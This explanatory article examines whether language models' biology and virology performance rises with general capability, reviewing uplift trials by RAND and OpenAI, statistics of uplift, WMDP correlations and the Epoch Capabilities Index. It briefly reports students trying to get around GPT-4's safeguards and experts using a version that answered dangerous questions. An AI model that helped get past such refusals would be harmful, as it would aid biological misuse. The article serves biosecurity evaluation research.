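# Does the biology and virology performance of general language models rise with their overall capability?

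## What is measured when a model is tested on biology

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Developers build general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to handle many kinds of task, including drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about cell biology. New models have tended to do better than old ones at most of these tasks. Whether their performance in biology, and in virology in particular, improves along with their other abilities matters because developers and governments look at tests of biological ability when they decide how strongly to guard a model.

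Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts and skills can be used for good or harm. A vaccine researcher has to grow viruses, keep cells alive and work out why an experiment failed, and someone trying to start an outbreak would need much the same skills. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* calls this the dual use dilemma of the life sciences, and adds that even research with the greatest potential for misuse may bring significant benefits. A model that scores higher on virology questions is therefore a better assistant to a vaccine laboratory and, safeguards aside, to someone planning harm.

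### Three levels of evidence

Researchers measure three things when they test biological ability: the answers a model gives on its own, the written or computer work a person does with a model's help, and the results a person gets in a laboratory. Good results on one measure have not always carried over to the next, so it matters a great deal which one a study used.

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Researchers can put the same questions to each new model, so they can compare scores across many models over time. But these tests don't involve people using the model for real work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a high score does not imply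 that the model's users will do better at real tasks, and that test questions that have leaked into the training data can distort the score.

Low scores are ambiguous too. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how developers report such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that readers often cannot tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the knowledge, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because its safeguards interfered. Even so, as Luca Righetti wrote in a 2026 essay for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, companies could for a time use benchmarks to help rule out risk, because models scored lower than experts. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, and a high score does not show what anyone could do with the model.

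An in silico task is one that people do in writing or on a computer, such as answering a hard question or writing code to analyse data. Studies of such tasks usually give a model to one group of people and withhold it from another. The results therefore also depend on the users, who have to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Many of these users are novices, whom Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, define as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. In that study, novices with models did much better than novices without them, but the models alone often did better still, so the participants were evidently not getting as much from the models as they could have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want every study to test people alone, the model alone,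 and people with the model. Without testing the model alone, a researcher cannot tell whether people worked with the model or just copied its answers.

In silico work cannot show whether a plan would succeed. That has to be tested in a wet lab, where people handle living cells, liquids and reagents. Wet-lab work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. In the largest public wet-lab trial of LLM assistance, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that the assistance did not significantly increase how many novices completed the main sequence of tasks, although models already outscored experts on benchmarks at the time.

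Laboratory results come closest to what people worry about, but they have limits. METR's essay notes that such a trial measures the model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it, so a weak result may reflect inexperienced users. Researchers also have to pick one route through a problem to study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of people working with models. One warned that finding no benefit on the chosen route does not rule out a benefit on the others.

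### The comparison group

A score for novices using a model means little without other groups' scores on the same test to compare it with. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 0.413 on average, where 1 is perfect. Novices with only the internet scored 0.104, experts 0.310, and the models working alone 0.411. Novices with models therefore scored about four times as high as novices with only the internet and about a third higher than experts, but about the same as the models alone.

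Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a language model than with only the internet or other ordinary resources. To measure it, people with access to the model are compared with an internet-only group. An expert baseline is the score that trained specialists reach on the same questions, usually with internet access but no language model. It shows whether a performance has reached a level that normally takes years of training. A model could greatly improve novices' scores and still leave them well below the specialists.

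Expert baselines also depend on the conditions under which the experts were tested. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, which is not how a virologist with a failed experiment would normally work. McCaslin and colleagues cite the complaint that some developers' reports describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

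The internet group has its own problem because the internet keeps changing. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and Zhang and colleagues had to steer their control participants around them. Excluding such tools gives a clean comparison, but with a way of working that fewer and fewer people use. If researchers allow the tools, they face what one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves a little with each study and a series of small differences can hide a large change in what people can do.

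### Putting a number on uplift

Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a task with the internet alone, and 20 of another 100 complete it with a model. The *difference* in success rates is 10 percentage points. The *risk ratio* is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, 20% ÷ 10% = 2. The *odds ratio* is the same calculation using odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 20/80 with the model and 10/90 without it, so the odds ratio is (20/80) ÷ (10/90) = 2.25.

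The three measures can give very different impressions. In the table below, the invented task gets easier with each row, but the risk ratio stays at 2.

| Successes, internet only | Successes, with a model | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40 points | 2 | 6 |

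"Twice as likely to succeed" can mean one extra success per hundred attempts, if the rate rises from 1% to 2%, or forty, if it rises from 40% to 80%. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but much larger when success is common. Zhang and colleagues confuse the two when they state in their summary that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. That figure is the odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the risk ratio was roughly 3.5.

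Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with the model by performance without it as the standard measure for safety work, because the ratio has no units and is easy to understand. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. They suggest treating that case as a warning sign of a new capability. With small groups, this would produce many false warnings. If each of ten novices has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding without the model, all ten will fail about a third of the time.

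Some researchers criticize the term "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects that it presupposes an improvement, when access to a model may have no effect or make people perform worse. It also notes that OpenAI has used the term for changes between model versions, with no human user involved. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept poorly defined and hard to measure unless researchers first specify the risk they have in mind.

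### Chance, and what "no significant difference" means

A difference between 20 successes and 10 could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. For 10 and 20 successes out of 100, the usual approximation gives an interval of 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points for the difference. With only 20 people in each group and the same success rates (2 against 4), the interval is about −12 to +32 points. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level when the interval excludes "no effect", which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. The larger trial's result is barely significant and the smaller trial's is far from significant, although the success rates are the same in both.

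Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If a model raised success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group would detect this about half the time, and a trial with 20 in each group would usually miss it. Reaching a power of 80%, a common target, takes around 200 people in each group. Even then, as *Replication of null results* explains, the trial would miss a real effect of that size one time in five.

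A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that there was no effect. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) states that the conventional test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Those data are compatible with a model that cuts novices' success rate to about a quarter or one that more than doubles it. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

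A small trial that does find a significant effect tends to overstate it, because only an unusually large observed difference can reach statistical significance in a small sample.

To show that an effect is absent or negligible, researchers need something like an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data exclude an effect that large. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this for safety studies, with a power of at least 95%, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead guards against false alarms by setting a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims, rather than the usual 5%, which makes real effects harder to detect in a trial of any given size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological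 laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis testing for such studies and asks for detailed description. Description may well help show where novices get stuck, but a claim about a trend needs comparable numbers.

### What "rises with general capability" could mean

The claim could be about many different models, about one developer's models over time, or about the people who use them, and each version needs its own evidence.

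The claim is that general capability and biology performance are correlated across models. Researchers give each model a general capability score, a single number that summarises its results on many benchmarks, and compare it with the model's biology score. A correlation coefficient near 1 means that the two scores lie almost on a rising straight line, and one near 0 means that they show no such pattern. A weak correlation would count against the claim, as would a set of models with similar general scores but widely different biology scores. METR notes in an essay that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across different domains, so a strong correlation may not be specific to virology. Because a correlation describes models as developers have chosen to build them, even a very strong one could leave open whether somebody could train a generally capable model that knows little virology.

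Within one developer's models, the claim is that each new release does better at biology than the last. A new model with stronger general abilities but no better biology score would count against it, unless the older model had already scored near the maximum or the new one refused more of the questions. Scores are also comparable only if the test stays the same. McCaslin and colleagues mention, for example, that OpenAI changed the multiple-choice benchmark ProtocolQA to open-ended questions for its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic.

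The most demanding version of the claim is that people achieve more with models' help as the models improve. A trial of one generation of models cannot establish this, however well it is run, because showing a rise requires results from at least two generations. Evidence for the claim would have to come from repeated trials with the same tasks, similar participants and the same comparison group, in which more capable models produced larger uplift. A later trial would count against the claim if it had enough power to detect a larger uplift and its results gave a narrow interval that excluded a larger uplift. A non-significant result from a small trial would be very weak evidence either way.

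Such series are hard to assemble. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that every new model requires new participants. The participants' skills also change. One interviewee thought that a complete beginner might get little from a model but succeed with it after six months of learning to use such tools, so uplift could grow even if the model stayed the same. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, but fitting one would require results from many trials on different models. METR's essay proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

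## The first trials: RAND and OpenAI in 2024

In January 2024, RAND, a non-profit research institute in the United States, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each published a trial of whether a language model helps people plan a biological attack. Both trials included a comparison group that had only the internet, which earlier work had lacked. In a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information about dangerous pathogens, and the researchers concluded that the models would make such pathogens widely accessible. But the exercise did not compare the students with people who had only a search engine, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of this research.

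### RAND's planning exercise

In a preliminary report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that models could produce worrying text about biological attacks, but they left open whether it would be useful in practice. Their final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of an attacker. The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, worked in 15 teams of three. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

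Twelve of the teams made up the main comparison. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model called LLM A, and one also had a model called LLM B. Both models were available in the summer of 2023. RAND withheld their names so that readers would not draw conclusions about the risk of any particular product. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models well. Three extra teams worked on the third scenario with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and one was expert in language models but had no background in biology or operations.

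Four judges with expertise in biology rated the plans' biological feasibility, and four with expertise in security rated their operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The judges then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest score on each plan, and scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a viability score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which suits the task because a plan fails if either its biological or its operational part fails. A plan rated 5 for one and 1 for the other gets √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.2, while a plan rated 3 for both gets 3.

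The main teams received these viability scores:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, 0.22 points lower than the four internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower (p = 0.25). The largest gain on either half of the score was 0.88 points in operational feasibility for LLM A (p = 0.14), but the same teams scored lower than the internet-only teams on biology. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

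Chat records and interviews help explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. One team found it "hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and it gave useful material only in small pieces. Users' impressions did not reliably match their results. The team in scenario 1 was pleased with LLM B and said it had got the information it needed, yet it received the lowest score of the twelve.

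Scores differed much more between teams than between conditions. The two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest, although they had a model. The team of language-model experts scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. That score may be inflated, because the team finished late and only four judges rated its plan, without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues also found that the team's biology score came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature, not from the model.

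The RAND researchers concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack, but added that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), which said the results suggested that "today's LLMs do not increase the operational risk" of an attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that similar wording in RAND's announcement might overstate the findings, since the exercise had tested only the ability to write a plan.

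### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI published its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. The trial tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with 100 people working alone. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4.

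The students used the standard GPT-4, which refuses some requests. The experts, whom OpenAI vetted and supervised in person, used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions. OpenAI gave them this version because refusals would have hidden some of what the model could do.

Gryphon Scientific, which had also worked on the RAND study, wrote five tasks covering five stages of a hypothetical attack. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. The participants had five hours and typically finished in about three. A virologist scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. The main measures, both on a ten-point scale, were accuracy (whether an answer had all the key steps) and completeness (whether it had the details needed to carry them out).

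Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts with only the internet. People with GPT-4 were no faster, their answers were no more original, and they found the tasks just as difficult. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

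The experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students'. Knowing more biology may have helped the experts get more out of the model, but they also had a model that didn't refuse. A keyword search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. (Using GPT-4 to classify the responses showed a smaller relative gap, 28% against 17%.) OpenAI also noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. On the other hand, about half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. The trial cannot separate the effects of biology knowledge, refusals and experience with language models.

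The gain in completeness may not be entirely real either. GPT-4 tends to write long answers full of relevant details. Someone searching the web may find the same details but leave them out of their answer, and so score lower despite knowing just as much.

### The dispute over significance

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, but added in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without an adjustment for multiple comparisons. Much of the criticism of the study focused on that footnote.

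The adjustment reduces the risk of false positives from making many comparisons. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures and five tasks, for experts and students separately, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 comparisons. Without it, each comparison would have a 5% chance of a false positive even if GPT-4 had no effect. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

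OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If the correction covers all 50 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.1% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% but makes real effects much harder to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold would have only about a one-in-four chance at the stricter one.

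Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction. He wrote that it is meant to restrain researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a hypothesis and then report whichever one worked. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to the model makes people more accurate, so it should have combined the accuracy scores and run a single test. By OpenAI's own account, the result of that test would have been significant. Marcus suspected an honest error, but one that made the risk look smaller than it was.

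OpenAI had itself warned against relying on statistical significance, because standard methods are designed mainly to avoid false positives, while a false negative could do far more harm in an evaluation of dangerous abilities. It interpreted its results as showing that the research-only GPT-4 may well improve experts' access to information about biological threats. OpenAI and Marcus therefore agreed that the gains might be real, but disagreed about which statistical test to run and how reassuring the headline result should be.

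Marcus has the better argument about which test to use, with one reservation. The trial was meant to answer one main question, and a single test of total accuracy, chosen in advance, would not have needed a correction for 50 comparisons. But a test picked after the results are known is less convincing, because other measures, such as completeness or the share of high scores, would also have been reasonable. Marcus himself called for a larger trial with one preregistered test, which researchers publicly commit to before they collect the data.

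Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on all five. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses that all come up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. That figure applies only if the five results are independent, and they aren't, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the 25 with GPT-4 happened to be slightly better biologists, they would tend to do better on all five.

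He also noted that on one task, experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach the threshold (4 of 25, compared with 1 of 25 without it). If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach the threshold anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

### How much the null results support

Neither trial had enough participants to rule out a sizeable effect. In the RAND trial, each team produced one plan, so the relevant sample size is the number of teams. The main comparison had only twelve, with one for each combination of scenario and condition, which meant an unusual team could distort the result. In scenario 4, for example, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and received the lowest score in its condition.

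RAND's published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the average effect of having a model. For LLM A alone, the interval is roughly −1.8 to +2 points. Two points is a lot on a scale where the average plan scored between 3 and 4. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their trial could detect a difference of about one point, but it would have detected a true effect of that size only about half the time. They also thought that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. That looks too low, because the number of teams needed grows with the square of the precision, so going from 1 point to 0.22 takes about twenty times as many.

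OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It had limited the number of participants partly for safety, because everyone who takes part in such a study learns something about creating biological threats. A larger trial, or a repeat with new participants, would give a more precise answer but spread that knowledge to more people, at least if the tasks were this close to an actual attack.

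Refusals also limit the RAND result. LLM A's users got little help with biology partly because the model refused to give it, so the exercise tested the model together with its safeguards. That is appropriate for judging what an ordinary user could do with a public chatbot in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of the model's knowledge. The larger gain among OpenAI's experts, who had the version without refusals, is at least consistent with refusals having reduced the help LLM A's users got.

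Both trials also judged only written work, so they could have overstated or understated how much a model helps. A model might improve a written plan without making its user more likely to succeed. It might also be most useful when a lab experiment goes wrong and the user needs advice, which neither trial could test because participants did no experiments.

The scoring in both trials could hide differences in performance. Walsh pointed out that in OpenAI's trial, a person who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps, and could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. The rule made sense because a real attempt would fail at the missing step, but it hid improvements on later steps. RAND gave each plan only two ratings. Mouton and colleagues noted that two plans could receive the same biology score for very different reasons, and they wanted finer categories in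 future studies.

Finally, the results apply to the models of 2023. OpenAI tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis tools. Mouton and colleagues stressed that they had not measured how far the models fell short, so they could not tell whether the next generation would be good enough or the task would stay out of reach. Several generations have followed, and Zhang and colleagues later found large and significant gains for novices on written and computer tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology.

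The trials also do not show whether uplift grows as models improve. OpenAI tested only one generation of model. RAND tested two models but did not name them, so readers cannot compare their general capability scores to check whether the more capable one helped more. The two trials cannot be combined into a trend either, because RAND gave teams weeks to write an open-ended plan, while OpenAI gave individuals a few hours to answer fixed questions. The trials do provide an early reference point, showing that any help models gave with planning in 2023 was too small or too variable for trials of this size to establish.

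### The sceptical reading and a reply

By the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues had used this evidence to argue more broadly for scepticism. The 13 authors included academics and staff of Cohere and Mistral AI, two companies that develop language models. They found four studies of whether language models help people obtain information for an attack: the 2023 student exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test by Anthropic, which reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail to judge whether the effect was significant. They concluded that public models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

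Besides these results, they stressed that information is only one early step in a long process. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills, and no study had connected better access to information with success at the later stages. They also cited research in which general models struggled to outperform models built for a particular field. They therefore recommended that researchers pay more attention to models trained specifically on biology, or for biological tasks, than to general-purpose models.

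That recommendation depends on whether general models get better at biology as their overall capability rises. If they learn little practical biology unless a developer trains them for it, concentrating on the specialised models makes sense. If their biology improves along with everything else, a developer could produce a model with hazardous knowledge without intending to, and a policy aimed at specialised models would not cover it. The 2024 trials could not settle which was true, but there was already evidence of change. Peppin and colleagues themselves quoted OpenAI's finding that its newer o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, although OpenAI still rated the risk as limited because non-experts would lack the laboratory skills.

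Peppin and colleagues were right that nobody had demonstrated a significant effect, but they went too far in treating this as evidence that the effect was negligible. Of the three studies with an internet comparison, one was too small to exclude a large benefit, one had a positive result whose significance depended on a disputed correction, and one had not been reported in full. Peppin and colleagues did acknowledge the small samples, and although they called biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat, they wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility.

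Others were already more concerned. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, reported that general models had improved substantially since May 2024 on tests of expertise relevant to biological weapons. It found that this rapid progress made it increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future, though the real-world impact remained unclear. The tests mostly measured models answering questions on their own, so they did not directly contradict the trials, but they did make the trials' results look dated. Even so, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion as before in the version of their review they presented at a conference that June.

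In the same month, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that existing safety assessments underestimated the danger. RAND published this paper as well as the reassuring 2024 study. The final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, came out in December 2025.

Brent and McKelvey mainly disputed the assumption, found in existing assessments, that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public. They argued that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, explains that what looks like one mysterious skill can be broken down into separate abilities, and that a model may be able to give explicit guidance on each. As historical support, Brent and McKelvey described people without formal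 training who had taught themselves difficult technical work. They also held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task.

They also complained that the usual benchmarks miss the ways models can help both beginners and skilled people. This is a fair criticism of question-and-answer tests, but it applies less well to OpenAI's trial, which included experts and found its largest gains among them.

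Brent and McKelvey's own evidence also has gaps. Accurate instructions show what the model can produce, but Brent and McKelvey did not have novices follow them in a laboratory, or compare those novices with others who had only the internet. The historical cases show that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed, but not how often amateurs try and fail. The best-known case involved chemistry, so it is uncertain how well the lesson applies to work with living cells.

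Still, the paper identified an assumption that the sceptics had not tested. Peppin and colleagues relied on laboratory skill as a barrier, while Brent and McKelvey argued that models could guide people past it. At the time, neither side could cite a controlled trial in which novices had done the laboratory work.

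## How closely hazardous biology scores follow general capability across models

Peppin and colleagues' advice depends on whether general models learn hazardous biology as they improve. Researchers can check this without recruiting participants, by testing whether the models that do best overall also score highest on hazardous biology. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this, although biology was a small part of the study.

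*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* mainly examines whether tests that developers present as measures of safety capture anything besides general ability. If a "safety" score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. One of the tests it examines is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards.

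### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 tests of general ability. The tests included school mathematics, common-sense reasoning, medical exam questions and MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. They ran the same analysis on 27 base models, which have not had that training.

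Tests differ in difficulty and in how widely models' scores vary, so the researchers rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each entry then shows how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average.

They then reduced the 12 columns to one number per model with principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most, called the first principal component. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capability score is

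capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores on the 12 tests among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. If the tests measured unrelated abilities, it would account for only about a twelfth (8%) in a large sample. Chat models' capability scores ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

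Finally, they compared the capability scores with the scores on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. This puts the models in order on both measures and checks how well the two orders agree. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for general capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 for biology. Two of the models are one place out, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because only the order matters, the method works even if biology scores rise along a curve instead of a straight line.

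The researchers also correlated the safety scores with training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. Where no published figure existed, they estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

### The results for hazardous knowledge

The correlations for WMDP were among the strongest in the study:

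| WMDP questions | With capability, chat models | With compute, chat models | With capability, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | −90.8% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% | −88.4% |

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues scored their safety tests so that a higher score meant a safer model. On WMDP, knowing less counts as safer, so a model that answered more questions correctly got a lower score. Measured by ordinary accuracy, the correlation between hazardous biology knowledge and general capability was +0.875.

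WMDP's hazardous biology questions behaved like a test of general ability, judging by their correlation with the capability score. Among the chat models, pairs of the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. The tests' correlations with the capability score were higher, averaging 83%, partly because the score is calculated from them. WMDP biology was not used to calculate the score, yet it followed the score more closely than eight of the 12 tests did.

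The researchers also measured how often chat models refused direct requests for harmful biological and chemical help, and found almost no relationship with capability (−9.3%). More capable models knew more about the hazards but were not reliably better at refusing dangerous requests.

Ren and colleagues concluded that models' potential for weaponisation increases significantly as they become more capable. Their data show only that more capable models tend to score higher on WMDP, which tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list.

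The estimate is also less precise than percentages given to three figures suggest. A 95% confidence interval for the biology correlation would run from about 0.73 to 0.94 if the 26 models were independent, but they come from only eight developers, and eight of them belong to a single family, Qwen1.5. Models in a family tend to share training data and methods, so the study has fewer than 26 independent data points.

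The main limitation is that this 2024 result comes from small and mid-sized open models, which anyone can download. The largest had 180 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and when they added OpenAI's GPT-4o in an appendix, its general score was clearly higher than all the others. Newer evidence is needed to show whether the same pattern holds among today's far stronger models.

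### A general score that spans several years

Adding new models to the 2024 table would not work well, because strong models now get nearly everything right on some of the old tests, a problem called saturation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate.

The method comes from educational testing. Examiners can compare two students who sat different exams if enough other students sat both, because the overlap shows which exam was harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and relied on the overlaps to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's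 *Overview*.

Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, its difficulty D and its slope α. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) determines how quickly scores change around that point. A computer program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together, without using the models' release dates or training compute.

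The capability scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those numbers are arbitrary, but differences between models are meaningful. The current version also gives a range of plausible values for every model except these two.

Take an invented biology test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15. For a model with a capability of 130, α(C − D) is 0.15 × (−10) = −1.5, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. Other models would score as follows:

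| Capability | Expected score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5% | – |
| 130 | 18% | 13 points |
| 140 | 50% | 32 points |
| 150 | 82% | 32 points |
| 160 | 95% | 13 points |

Capability rises by the same amount in each row, but the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. These changes in pace come from the test's difficulty and slope. Someone who tested only the models at 130 and 140 might wrongly conclude that developers had made a breakthrough in biology, and someone who tested only the last two might wrongly think that progress in biology was ending. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had risen roughly in a straight line over time, so steady general progress can look like a sudden jump on one test.

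The jump looks more sudden when the slope, α, is steeper. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 2.77/α points of capability, or roughly 18 points on the invented test. Epoch AI gives a real example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. The rise takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A developer's scores could therefore climb gradually over several releases on WeirdML, but make most of the same rise from one release to the next on ARC-AGI.

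Raw scores from different tests are not comparable either. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, that scored 78% on one mathematics test and 19% on another. A model could likewise score 80% on one biology test and 20% on another simply because the second test is harder, even if its knowledge of biology is not uneven.

### One dominant dimension

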